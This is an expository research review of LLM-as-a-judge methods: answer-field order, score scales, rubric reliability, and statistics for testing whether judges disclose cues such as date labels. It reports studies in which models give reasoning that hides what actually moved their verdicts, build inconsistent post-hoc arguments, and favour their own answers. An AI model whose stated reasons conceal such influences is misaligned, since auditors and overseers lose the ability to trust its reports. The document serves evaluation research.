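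Wan, Jia and Li (2025), in *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, studied how a model's initial leaning affects its reasoning. They tested three small open-weight models, Mistral-7B, Llama3-8B and OLMo2-7B, on multiple-choice questions. First they measured the probability $P(A_i \mid Q)$ that a model gave to each of $n$ options $A_i$ when it had to answer question $Q$ directly. They then summarised its uncertainty as

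$$H = -\frac{1}{\log n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} P(A_i \mid Q) \log P(A_i \mid Q).$$

This is 1 when all the options are equally likely and 0 when the model is certain. When a judge chooses between two responses and assigns 95% probability to one, the value is about 0.29.

The most detailed results are for Mistral-7B on commonsense questions. When the model initially leaned strongly towards one answer, it wrote shorter rationales, gave less justification for rejecting the other options and more often ended up supporting that answer. Its accuracy on these questions was 71.1% when it answered directly and 69.0% when it reasoned first. On algebra word problems, reasoning first raised its accuracy from 21.7% to 34.3%.

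These correlations may also reflect how easy the questions are, since a model may be confident because a question is easy, and an easy question needs little discussion. The results of a second experiment are harder to explain this way. Wan and colleagues gave one model a rationale written by another, choosing questions on which the rationale supported a different answer from the one the reading model had leaned towards. The table shows how often the reading model switched to the rationale's answer.

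| Questions | Model reading the rationale | Strong initial leaning | Weak initial leaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | OLMo2-7B | 50.0% | 77.6% |
| CommonsenseQA | Mistral-7B | 51.0% | 83.3% |
| SocialIQA | OLMo2-7B | 41.7% | 56.5% |
| SocialIQA | Mistral-7B | 38.0% | 69.8% |

The results show that a model with a strong leaning often gives an answer unsupported by the text it was given, though ignoring another model's rationale can be sensible if the rationale is wrong. A model is presumably less likely to contradict its own rationale, partly because the same leaning influenced what it wrote.

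In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) looked for unfaithful reasoning without planting any cues. They wrote 4,834 pairs of questions in which the second question reverses the comparison in the first, such as whether place A is south of place B and whether B is south of A. One answer in each pair should be yes and the other no. Fifteen models answered each question ten times, reasoning step by step before answering.

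Arcuschin and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Flash whether the Ajay River in India is south of Salar de Arizaro in Argentina, and it answered no in 198 of 200 runs. In the run they reproduce, it correctly reasoned that India is in the Northern Hemisphere. When they reversed the question, it still answered no in 126 of 200 runs. This time it argued that "south of" has no meaningful sense for places on different continents. Each argument looks like the basis for its answer, but the model didn't apply the same standard to both questions.

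A pair of questions counted as unfaithful if the model's accuracy on the two differed by at least 50 percentage points, its answers to similar questions leaned towards yes or no by at least 5 points, and it did worse on the question whose correct answer went against that leaning. GPT-4o-mini was unfaithful on 13.49% of pairs and Claude 3.5 Haiku on 7.42%. The rates were much lower for models that wrote a reasoning trace, at 0.37% for DeepSeek R1 and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a small reasoning budget.

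Rewording a question might also lead a model to recall different facts, which could produce the same pattern without any prior leaning. Arcuschin and colleagues acknowledge this, but they found that the leaning was partly detectable in models' internal states before the reasoning began. Different recall also would not explain the unfaithful pairs in which a model changed its argument without a biased change in the facts. Among the models with enough unfaithful pairs to analyse, a median of 18% were of this kind.

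Like a judge's task, the questions ask for a comparison, and a judge that always chooses whichever response comes first makes a similar error. However, a bad argument about geography is easier to expose than one about the quality of an essay, where good arguments may exist on both sides. The low rates also measure only this kind of inconsistency, not how often a model would disclose the influence of a date label.

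### Does field order improve the verdict?

If judges that give reasons first agreed much better with human graders, developers would have a simple reason to choose that order. Chiang and Lee tested whether they do, using GPT-3.5 Turbo on two sets of human ratings, SummEval for summaries and Topical-Chat for conversational replies. They averaged 20 scores for each text and calculated the correlation with the human ratings, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no linear relationship.

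| Quality rated | Score only | Verdict-first | Reasons-first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary: coherence | 0.344 | 0.557 | 0.635 |
| Summary: consistency | 0.328 | 0.473 | 0.537 |
| Summary: fluency | 0.361 | 0.451 | 0.479 |
| Summary: relevance | 0.353 | 0.509 | 0.444 |
| Conversation: naturalness | 0.408 | 0.524 | 0.573 |
| Conversation: coherence | 0.443 | 0.477 | 0.486 |
| Conversation: engagingness | 0.557 | 0.567 | 0.628 |
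| Conversation: groundedness | 0.358 | 0.580 | 0.725 |

Reasons-first did better on seven of the eight qualities, but Chiang and Lee concluded that neither order was significantly better. The difference between verdict-first and score-only was larger, with averages of 0.52 and 0.39. The explanation cannot have caused this improvement, because the model wrote it after the score. Chiang and Lee suggest that a model required to explain its score gives one that is easier to explain.

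They also found that removing the words "score only" and asking an open question about quality raised the average to 0.49, even though most replies still contained just a number. So most of the improvement may simply come from dropping a restrictive instruction.

Later studies disagree about the effect of order. Jia and colleagues tested Falcon-7b-instruct on Amazon's internal ratings of conversations with an assistant. The rank correlation with human ratings was 0.10 when the model gave its score first and 0.23 when it gave its analysis first. The score-first judge recognised only 1% of the satisfactory conversations as satisfactory. The analysis-first prompt also listed four things to examine, including the user's goal and feedback, which may account for some of the improvement. Wen, Ke and colleagues (2025), in *HPSS*, found that on Topical-Chat it made a negligible difference whether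 GPT-4o-mini explained its score before giving it, afterwards or not at all.

Order can also change how severe a judge is without making it more accurate. In *LLM as a Scorer*, Chen, Chu and Nakayama (2024) swapped the "score" and "reasons" fields in a JSON record and asked GPT models to rate problems in 25 sets of dialogues, with 10 as the most severe. The average score from an early version of GPT-4 rose from 3.26 with the score first to 5.34 with the reasons first. The average from a later version, GPT-4-1106, hardly changed, going from 7.69 to 7.54. Chen and colleagues did not compare the scores with human ratings, so it is unclear which of the early version's averages was more accurate. Even so, a developer who changes the field order will probably need to reset any threshold based on the old scores.

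The newest of these comparisons favours verdict-first. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) had two judges, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and gpt-oss-20b, decide whether answers to medical and scientific questions met particular criteria. Verdict-first was the most accurate format in five of eight settings. It made the judges better at recognising criteria that an answer met but worse at recognising those it did not meet. The correct verdicts came from a majority vote of three stronger models, so accuracy here measures agreement with other models rather than with people.

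Zhang and colleagues also used the verdicts to train small models. Those trained on verdict-first judgements scored highest or tied for highest in 12 of 16 comparisons. The advantage was clearest with the smaller judge, and with gpt-oss-20b most differences were within the variation between runs. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a weak judge may write an inaccurate critique and then follow it to a wrong verdict. If so, making the verdict depend on the reasons, which is what attracts an auditor to the reasons-first order, can also make the verdict worse.

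Verdict-first rationales were also more consistent with their verdicts in seven of the eight settings, according to another model that checked them. Jia and colleagues had found the reverse with Falcon-7b-instruct, whose scores did not always match the explanations that followed. Neither result measures faithfulness, because a model that has already given a verdict can write a perfectly consistent rationale for it, whatever determined the verdict.

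Only one judge in these studies of field order, gpt-oss-20b, can write a separate reasoning trace before filling in either field. Field order probably affects the verdict less for newer judges that reason first in this way.

Earlier text can still affect later ratings in current models. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026) tested whether judges could recognise good explanations of why a request had been denied. In one prompt, GPT-6 Luna rated whether acting on an explanation would work, then rated the explanation's quality. The quality ratings had an AUROC (the probability that a judge scores a randomly chosen good item above a randomly chosen bad one) of 0.94, compared with 0.89 when the researchers asked about quality in a separate call. The separate call removed both the earlier question and the model's answer to it, so the question alone may explain the higher AUROC in the combined prompt.

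Reasoning before a verdict can also reduce some biases. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) measured harmful self-preference, a judge's tendency to favour its own answer when it is the worse one. On programming problems, Llama-3.1-8B's average score on this measure fell from 65.4% to 21.1% when it reasoned first, and Llama-3.3-70B's fell from 44.1% to 34.8%. The comparison was with no reasoning, rather than with reasons given after the verdict. Reasoning may help here because a judge can work out whether a program is correct, whereas it can't work out in the same way which of two essays deserves a higher mark.

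There is no good case, based on accuracy, for always using the same order. Giving reasons first seems more accurate for judgements that need working out, but developers should test both orders on the judge they are using.

### The length of the reason

Studies that change the order of the verdict and the reasons often change the length of the reasons too. Zhang and colleagues asked for a "brief justification" in the verdict-first format but set no such limit on the critique in the reasons-first format.

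When a judge writes its verdict first, the length of the rationale that follows can affect only how much the reader learns. A length limit in a reasons-first format also restricts the reasoning that the verdict can draw on.

A one-sentence limit can hide a decisive cue even when the sentence is true. Suppose the judge of the salt answers gives Response 1 3 points for clarity and 1 for its recent date, and gives Response 2 3.5 points for mentioning severe cold. Response 1 wins by 4 points to 3.5, but would lose without the date. If asked for a one-sentence reason, the judge may reasonably cite clarity, the strongest point in the winner's favour. With room for a second point, it could also mention the date. Models need not add up points like this, but the example shows how a cue can decide a close comparison without being the main reason for the verdict.

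More space for reasoning doesn't guarantee disclosure, however. Arcuschin and colleagues found almost no correlation between the length of a model's reasoning and its unfaithfulness ($r = 0.009$). Claude 3.7 Sonnet was slightly more unfaithful with a reasoning budget of 64,000 tokens than with one of 1,024, partly because it made up grounds for answering questions it had previously declined for lack of information. Because these results concern how long models chose to write, or were allowed to reason, before answering, they don't show what happens when a prompt limits a judge's rationale to one sentence.

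Some of the studies of field order above removed the rationale entirely, but none varied its length while keeping the order fixed. Separating the effects of length and order would take four versions of the same judge: verdict-first and reasons-first, each with a one-sentence reason and with a full paragraph. If the date appeared in the paragraphs but not in the single sentences, in either order, the length limit would be the likely cause of the omission. If it appeared only when the reasons came first, order would be the likely cause. Requiring the judge to quote the answers before its verdict would also change the content of the reasons, so it needs a separate comparison.

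The same test should record how much swapping the dates changes the verdicts in each version. In a reasons-first format, a longer rationale gives the model more room to mention the date before it decides. Once it has written that Response 2 dates from 1950, its verdict can depend on that sentence as well as on the label. The format in which the model reveals the bias most often could therefore also make the bias stronger.

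## Score scales, rubrics and the reliability of verdicts

An answer format determines where a judge gives its reasons and what form its verdict can take, such as a pass or fail, a number from 1 to 5, or a set of scores for separate criteria. Verdicts in each of these forms can be reliable in three senses. The judge may give the same verdict when it grades the same answer again (test-retest reliability), agree with human graders, or reach verdicts that follow from the criteria in its instructions.

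Suppose a judge compares 100 pairs of answers and always picks Response 1. On a second run it gives the same 100 verdicts, so its test-retest reliability is perfect. It agrees with human graders 80% of the time, because they prefer Response 1 in 80 of the pairs. However, only half of its verdicts match the fields it fills in for accuracy and clarity, which favour Response 2 in the other 50 pairs.

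Even the 80% is misleading. Cohen's kappa corrects a rate of agreement for chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each grader uses each verdict. A judge that always picks Response 1 would agree with these graders on 80% of pairs, but its expected chance agreement is also 80%, so its kappa is zero.

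Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, found a milder version of this problem. They tested 21 judges with reasoning traces switched off and the temperature, which controls randomness, set to 0. Qwen 3 8B had the highest test-retest reliability, at 0.992, but also the strongest position bias. Given each pair in both orders, it chose the response in its favoured position about 69% of the time. On JudgeBench, where one response in each pair is objectively correct, its kappa was only 0.289. Claude Opus 4.6 had almost no position bias and a kappa of 0.875 on the same benchmark.

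On MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions, the judges' percentage agreement with humans exceeded their kappa by 34 to 41 points. Norman and colleagues attribute the gap to chance agreement, but chance can't explain all of it. With three equally common labels (first, second or tie), 85% agreement corresponds to a kappa of about 0.78, but they report about 0.48. Their percentages exclude pairs that the human graders called ties, which probably accounts for much of the remaining gap.

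A judge can also agree with humans without assessing the quality in question. According to *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026), graders blind to that quality still reproduced 55% to 67% of the labels in five public datasets.

Averaging repeated runs makes a judge's scores more stable but doesn't necessarily bring them closer to human graders' scores. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026), 12 judges scored student essays in compact JSON. One or two runs were enough for stable scores, but on three of the four sets of English essays, the judges were still less accurate than a second trained human grader.

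### How the scale moves the score

A judge that gives a pass or fail has to set a threshold, and the verdict doesn't show where it is. Two judges could rank the same answers identically and still pass very different numbers of them.

Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, tested ten reasoning models as judges, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, all returning JSON. In one task, the judges saw a difficult question, its correct answer and a model's response, and marked the response correct or incorrect. They were right 96.5% of the time on average. Their leniency, meaning the share of a judge's errors in which it accepted a wrong answer, varied much more than their accuracy. It differed by up to 56.1 percentage points between models, and detailed prompts lowered it by 28.9 points.

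These large swings come from few errors, since 96.5% accuracy on 600 items leaves about 21 mistakes per judge. The accuracy figure is also inflated, because the "correct" label for 553 of the items was the verdict that at least 90% of the judge designs gave.

In the same study, the judges rated the sentiment and toxicity of sentences on four different scales. After conversion to a common scale of 1 to 7, their average scores differed from human ratings by only 0.11 points. But changing the scale alone shifted a judge's average by up to 0.93 points. On a scale from −3 to 3, judges overrated toxicity by 0.31 points on average, perhaps because they read zero as "neutral" rather than as the midpoint.

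Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, compared six judges, including GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B, with 12 human raters. They measured agreement between the judges and the humans with the intraclass correlation, which is 1 when two sets of scores are identical and falls when one set is consistently higher, even if the rankings match. Agreement was 0.853 on a 0–5 scale, 0.805 on a 0–10 scale and 0.840 on a 0–100 scale.

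The scale also affected how consistently a judge rated the same items. The average correlation between a judge's ratings on the three scales was 0.95 for toxicity but 0.74 for MT-Bench answers. The task therefore matters more than these small differences between scales, and 0–10, the weakest scale overall, was the best on MT-Bench. Vaugrante and Hagendorff found that finer scales did slightly better, so there is little reason to recommend one scale for everything. But an experiment that compares scores in JSON with verdicts in prose should use the same scale for both, or researchers may attribute an effect of the scale to the format.

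Judges are also sensitive to how a prompt presents the levels of a scale. Li, Dou and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, asked five judges to write feedback on a response and then score it from 1 to 5. They changed one part of the scoring prompt at a time and kept the response the same. They listed the levels from 5 down to 1 or in random order, renamed them with letters or Roman numerals, or added a reference answer labelled with a score. The table shows how often the score differed from the one given with the ordinary prompt, which listed the levels from 1 to 5 and had no reference answer, across the 2,780 responses in BiGGen Bench.

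| Change to the prompt | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V3 | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-8B | Mistral-Small-24B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levels from 5 to 1 | 24% | 24% | 29% | 46% | 31% |
| Levels in random order | 23% | 31% | 26% | 35% | 28% |
| Letters for numbers | 18% | 20% | 25% | 31% | 25% |
| Roman numerals | 17% | 20% | 29% | 33% | 22% |
| Reference answer with score 5 | 46% | 39% | 38% | 36% | 35% |

Most of the changes were small. When GPT-4o gave a different score with the levels listed in descending order, the difference averaged about 1.2 points. Some scores would probably have changed between runs anyway, but the researchers did not run the ordinary prompt twice to measure how many.

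A changed score isn't always less accurate. When the levels ran from highest to lowest, the rank correlation between GPT-4o's scores and human scores rose slightly, from 0.567 to 0.584. A reference answer with full marks caused the most changes for four of the five judges, but it also gave them useful information and consistently produced some of the most accurate scores. Reference answers labelled 1 to 4 are more worrying because they pulled the scores of DeepSeek-V3 and both Qwen3 models towards the number on the label.

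In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026) compare a list of score levels to a multiple-choice question, and find that models tend to choose levels in certain positions. When a prompt asks for scores on several criteria at once, the order of the criteria also affects the scores. For most models, averaging over a few random orders of the levels reduced the error from position bias, though this requires extra model calls.

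### Do criterion scores explain the verdict?

Many rubrics ask a judge to score several criteria before it gives an overall verdict. The record looks like an account of how the judge decided. In *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025) tested whether it is, using Arena-Hard-Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult user queries. Four judges compared pairs of answers on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, with a brief justification for each. In the same reply, they then considered how much weight each criterion deserved and gave an overall verdict.

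The researchers put the verdicts and the criterion scores on a five-point scale and fitted a linear regression:

$$o_i = \beta_0 + \sum_{j=1}^{5} \beta_j f_{ij} + \epsilon_i.$$

Here $o_i$ is the overall verdict in comparison $i$, $f_{ij}$ is the score on criterion $j$, $\beta_j$ is the weight that best fits all the verdicts, and $\epsilon_i$ is whatever the criteria leave over. The share of the variance in verdicts that the regression explains is

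$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (o_i - \hat{o}_i)^2}{\sum_i (o_i - \bar{o})^2},$$

where $\hat{o}_i$ is the verdict that the regression predicts and $\bar{o}$ is the average verdict. If the judge simply added up its criterion scores, $R^2$ would be 1. Feuer and colleagues also tried a version with squares and products of the scores, in case the judges combined them in a more complicated way, but it explained only 2 to 4 percentage points more.

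On average, about 55% of the variance remained unexplained even with the better of the two models. The judges differed widely:

| Judge | Variance unexplained |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 26.2% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 44.6% |
| QwQ-32B, with reasoning | 51.9% |
| QwQ-32B, without reasoning | 60.0–60.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, with reasoning | 70.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, without reasoning | 87.4–90.5% |

The judges had instructions to reweight the criteria for each question, and a judge might reasonably give style more weight for a poem than for a proof. The regression uses the same weights for every question, so a judge could follow its instructions perfectly and still fit badly. These figures therefore don't mean that 55% of the verdicts were wrong or random.

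However, reweighting may not explain much. Feuer and colleagues found rank correlations above 0.93 between most pairs of criteria. If the criteria are as closely correlated in individual comparisons as in the final rankings of models, the five scores nearly always agree on which response is better, and changing their weights would make little difference.

Parsing failures are a more serious problem for the highest figures. When a script could not extract a score, the researchers recorded "no preference". This happened to 13% to 40% of DeepSeek-R1-32B's scores in four of five settings, but to only 0.06% of GPT-4o-mini's. If the script could read the overall verdict but not the criterion scores, the missing scores would look like a departure from the rubric. GPT-4o-mini's 26% is therefore the most trustworthy figure in the table. Unless reweighting explains the difference, that figure is still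 too high for the model's criterion scores to account fully for its verdicts.

The gap almost disappears in the benchmark's final rankings of models, where the criteria explain 99.8% of the variance. Feuer and colleagues object that the ranking method hides real uncertainty. Some of the improvement is probably legitimate, because errors in single verdicts tend to cancel out over hundreds of questions. But this averaging doesn't help an auditor who wants to know why one answer lost, because the auditor has only the record of that verdict.

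A high $R^2$ would not show that the record is faithful. If a date label adds a point to each of the newer answer's criterion scores, those scores can predict the verdict perfectly and still leave out the label's role. The judge may also form an overall impression first and fill in every field to match.

Researchers on human grading call this second pattern a halo effect, and it remains unclear whether LLM judges show more of it than trained people do. Scoring each criterion in a separate call halved the effect in Sunkavalli's study, and the software in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) uses separate calls by default to reduce it. Separate calls stop the score for one criterion from influencing the next, but they don't remove a date label that appears in every prompt.

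### Separating the grader from the answer

When two judges give an answer different scores, one may be stricter in general or they may disagree about that particular answer. Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Score*, show how to tell these cases apart with a statistical model. Their work comes from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates AI systems. The model assumes that each score reflects a position $\phi$ on a hidden continuous scale:

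$$\phi = \beta_0 + \beta_{\text{grader}} + \beta_{\text{model}} + \beta_{\text{item}} + \beta_{\text{grader,item}}.$$

The terms after the overall average $\beta_0$ represent the grader's general leniency, the quality of the model that wrote the answer, the easiness of the question (the item), and any tendency of this grader to treat this question differently. A series of cutpoints $c_j$ then divides the hidden scale into the scores a grader can give:

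$$P(\text{score} \le j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(c_j - \phi)}}.$$

A pass-or-fail verdict has only one cutpoint. Suppose the cutpoint is at 0 and an average grader also places an answer at 0. That grader passes the answer half the time. A grader with a leniency of +1 passes it 73% of the time, and one with a leniency of −1 passes it 27% of the time. These two graders often disagree, but only about how good an answer must be to pass.

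Estimating these terms requires several graders to score the same answers. Dubois and colleagues then remove the grader term and recalculate the agreement between graders. In their example, agreement is worse than chance before this correction and substantially higher after it, which shows that the graders differed mostly in severity. All their examples use simulated data, so they illustrate the method but not the behavior of real judges.

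Real judges differ greatly in severity. Sunkavalli used a related model from educational testing on Brazilian practice essays, which are marked from 0 to 1,000. The judges, which included several versions of Claude Sonnet and Amazon's Nova, differed by up to 219 points in average severity. But their correlations with human scores were similar, between 0.47 and 0.56, because a constant difference between graders does not affect correlation. Replacing one model with its successor shifted scores by up to 133 points. Between 30 and 100 essays with human marks were enough to correct most of the recoverable error.

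*Play Favorites* (Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues, 2025) tested nine judges for self-preference, using a regression that controlled for human ratings of 5,364 answers. The regression estimated how each judge's scores rose with the human ratings, how lenient the judge was in general, and how many extra points it gave its own answers. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own answers, while Llama 3 8B marked its own down. Without the human ratings, a judge that wrote better answers would have looked biased for scoring them higher. The ratings are an imperfect standard, though, because the raters' chance-corrected agreement averaged only 0.28.

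These models can miss a bias shared by all the graders. If every judge gives extra points to answers labelled 2025, and the labels never change, the model's estimates of answer quality will include those points. Researchers need to swap the labels between answers and add a term for the label. They could also add a term for the answer format and one for the combination of format and label, to estimate whether the label moves verdicts more in JSON than in free prose.

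### What a rubric record can show

A rubric format is useful mainly because its fields are comparable. A developer can compare accuracy scores across thousands of answers, find the criteria on which judges disagree, or flag verdicts that contradict the scores beside them. The developer can also swap the labels and see which scores change. If the clarity score changes while the text stays the same, the label has biased that score, whatever the judge wrote in the clarity field.

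Verdicts in the same field are not fully comparable between judges. In *Autorubric* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash gave the same verdict on 78.5% of individual criteria, with a kappa of 0.53. A list of fields can also leave out things its designer did not expect. For example, a rubric with fields for accuracy and clarity has no obvious place for a judge to mention a date. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) notes that telling a judge what to attend to also permits it to ignore everything else.

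A researcher has to change a field to find out whether it affected the verdict. If an open-weight judge scores the criteria first, the researcher could lower its accuracy score from 4 to 2 and let the model continue from there. If the verdict often changes over many such trials, the accuracy score affects it, but only a label swap can show whether the date influenced that score. Some newer formats make a judge fix its notes on each criterion before it states a preference, but this leaves the same question open.

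## Measuring whether a judge discloses what moved it

Swapping a label shows whether it affects a judge's verdicts, but researchers also have to read the judge's rationales to find out whether the judge discloses the effect. They developed this two-part test on models that answer multiple-choice questions. They added a hint to the prompt, saw whether the answer changed, and then checked whether the reasoning mentioned the hint.

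### Hints in multiple-choice questions

Turpin and colleagues made the method well known in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). They gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 prompts with example questions whose correct option was always in the same position. According to Barez, Wu and colleagues in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026), the models then often chose that position even when it was wrong. This lowered their accuracy by up to 36%, and their step-by-step reasoning never mentioned the pattern.

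Chen, Benton and colleagues applied the test to reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They used six kinds of hint and counted how often a model acknowledged a hint that had changed its answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so in about 25% of those cases and DeepSeek-R1 in about 39%.

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) repeated the experiment on 12 open-weight reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint, then again with a hint pointing to a particular wrong option. One hint attributed that option to a Stanford professor, another said the model had chosen it in an earlier conversation, and a third put it in a tag marked as the answer key. Young counted a hint as influential only if the model switched to the hinted option. A detector, another language model, then checked whether the reasoning trace acknowledged the hint.

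DeepSeek-R1's acknowledgement rate was 74.8%, nearly double the earlier 39%. To explain the difference, Young suggests that his hints were more explicit, that the hosted model may have changed, and that his detector accepted a broader range of acknowledgements. Neither figure is therefore a fixed property of the model.

The measured disclosure rate also depends on which text researchers search. A keyword search found the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning traces but only 28.6% of the visible answers. For GPT-OSS-120B the figures were 93% and 0%. Young told the models to select exactly one answer and didn't ask what had influenced them, so they had little reason to mention the hint in their visible answers, although he concludes that they suppress the acknowledgement there. Researchers who check only a judge's rationale could find no disclosure even if the judge openly discusses the label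 in its reasoning trace.

Random changes are a bigger problem when testing judges that compare two responses than when testing models on multiple-choice questions. With four options, a model that switches at random will land on the hinted one about a third of the time. A judge comparing two responses has only one other verdict, so if it first chose the response labelled as older, any random change will look like a preference for the newer one.

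### Net shift and flips

With two responses, researchers can swap the labels instead of adding a hint. Suppose a judge compares $n$ pairs, first with Response 1 labelled new and Response 2 labelled old, then with the labels reversed. Let $b$ be the number of pairs in which it chooses whichever response has the new label, and $c$ the number in which it chooses whichever has the old label. In the remaining pairs it chooses the same response both times. The verdict shift can then mean either of two things:

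$$\text{net shift} = \frac{b - c}{n}, \qquad \text{flip rate} = \frac{b + c}{n}.$$

In *The Silent Judge*, Marioriyad and colleagues defined the verdict shift as the share of verdicts that flip, but the figures they reported are net shifts. On explanatory answers, for example, GPT-4o chose Response 1 in 72 of 100 pairs when it had the new label and in 42 when it had the old one. The net shift is 30 points, but the number of flips could be anywhere from 30 to 86:

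| Possible case | Verdicts that followed the new label | Verdicts that followed the old label | Total flips | Net shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest flips | 30 | 0 | 30 | 30 points |
| In between | 40 | 10 | 50 | 30 points |
| Most flips | 58 | 28 | 86 | 30 points |

The selection rates alone can't show which case is right. For that, researchers need to publish the paired verdicts.

Suppose the middle row is right, and the 10 verdicts that followed the old label changed at random. Random flips should go both ways about equally often, so about 10 of the 40 verdicts that followed the new label were probably random too. That leaves 30 caused by the label, which is the net shift. The net shift is therefore the better estimate of the label's effect if the judge never prefers the old label. But if the judge trusts recent answers on medicine and old ones on Latin grammar, the two effects cancel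 and the net shift is misleading. Running the judge several times on each labelling shows how many flips are random.

McNemar's test checks whether the flips in one direction outnumber those in the other by more than chance would explain. It uses only the pairs that flipped:

$$\chi^2 = \frac{(b - c)^2}{b + c}.$$

A value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. The three rows of the table give 30, 18 and 10.5, so GPT-4o's preference for the newer label is significant in every case. A net shift of 4 points on 100 pairs is not. Even if it came from four flips towards the new label and none towards the old, random flips would all go the same way one time in eight. (With so few flips, an exact calculation is safer than the formula.)

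### Which rationales to count

The disclosure rate should cover only the items whose verdict the cue changed:

$$\text{disclosure rate} = \frac{\text{changed verdicts whose reasoning admits the cue's influence}}{\text{all changed verdicts}}.$$

A disclosure rate calculated over all rationales, rather than only those for verdicts the cue changed, mixes up how often the cue matters with how often the judge discloses its influence. If a date label changes 30 of a judge's 100 verdicts and the judge discloses this every time, its disclosure rate is 100%. Dividing by all 100 rationales gives 30%, which makes the judge seem to leave out the label's influence most of the time. A less biased judge with only 10 changed verdicts, all disclosed, would score 10% and seem to disclose even less.

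*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) tests for hidden biases by changing one attribute of an application for a job, a loan or a university place and comparing a model's decisions. An attribute counts as a hidden bias if changing it significantly shifts the decisions under McNemar's test and the model cites it in no more than 30% of the cases where the decision flipped. When loan applications included an added sentence about religion, Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. It cited religion in 12.4% of the flipped cases. In the rest, it described the same debt as a serious problem in one version and as acceptable in the other.

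A disclosure rate can depend heavily on whether it includes cases where the inserted reason did not change the output. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* reports an experiment that inserted reasons for leaving an item out of a list into DeepSeek-R1's reasoning traces. When the reason was plausible, the model disclosed it in 35.3% of all cases, but 43.6% of the lists included the item anyway. If none of those counted as disclosures, the rate among the lists that left the item out would be about 63%. When the inserted reason was a hatred of humans, the model disclosed it in only 5.1% of cases, and 26.4% of the lists included the item. The denominator explains little of this low rate, which would rise only to about 7% under the same assumption.

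When swapping the labels flips a judge's verdict, the pair has two rationales. Suppose the judge chooses Response 1 both without labels and when Response 1 has the new label, but chooses Response 2 when the labels are swapped. The label changed only the verdict for Response 2, so only that verdict's rationale has an influence to disclose. Counting both rationales would limit even a fully honest judge to a 50% disclosure rate. A third run without labels shows which rationale to check.

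Counting only changed verdicts misses cases where a label makes a judge more confident without changing its choice. Verdicts also change mainly in close comparisons, so the disclosure rate may not apply to easy ones. With an open-weight judge, researchers can measure smaller effects using the probability the model gives to each verdict.

### What a count of zero supports

A judge that never discloses a cue in a sample might still do so occasionally. If its true disclosure rate is $p$ and the cases are independent, the chance of seeing no disclosures in $n$ cases is $(1-p)^n$. Setting that chance to 5% gives an upper bound on $p$ with 95% confidence:

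$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

Marioriyad and colleagues found no acknowledgements in any of their runs of 100 pairs. Zero of 100 gives a 95% upper bound of about 3% on the disclosure rate, but the bound should be based only on the verdicts that the label changed. If the label changed 30 verdicts, the bound is 9.5%. If it changed only four, the bound is 53%, and the result is almost no evidence about disclosure. Pooling runs lowers the bound, though by less than the formula implies when the runs reuse the same pairs. The formula also assumes that the detector never misses a disclosure.

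### Mentioning a label and admitting its influence

A rationale can mention a label without disclosing that the label affected the verdict. In the salt example, the judge might write, "Response 1 is from 2025 and Response 2 is from 1950. On the chemistry alone, Response 1 is clearer." If swapping the dates flips the verdict, then the dates influenced it, even though the rationale attributes it to the chemistry alone. An auditor who trusts this rationale is worse off than one who reads a rationale that doesn't mention the dates.

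Judges also mention labels that seem to have no effect. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) labelled explanatory answers as written by Black or White authors. Gemma 3 27B mentioned the labels in 25% of its rationales and Qwen3-235B in 46%, but their net shifts were 0 and −3 points. Those net figures could hide flips in opposite directions. Still, a high mention rate is not evidence that a label swayed the judge.

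Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, use a stricter test than mention. They asked 15 open-weight models questions on which people reasonably disagree, and included information about the user's views. A trace counted only if it stated an intention to fit the answer to those views. If $F$ is the share of answers that follow the cue and $V$ is the share of those whose trace states the intention, the share of silent influence is

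$$U = F(1 - V).$$

A judge's disclosure rate can improve while its silent bias gets worse. Suppose a new prompt raises the disclosure rate $V$ from 50% to 75%, but also raises $F$, the share of verdicts that follow the cue, from 20% to 60%. The share of verdicts that silently follow the cue then rises from 10% to 15%. Studies should report $V$, $F$ and this silent share.

All 15 models stated the intention more often when the cue was in the user's message than when it came from a software tool, and more often when it was explicit than when they had to infer it. A judge that discusses a date label might therefore say nothing about a date it has to infer from a retrieved document.

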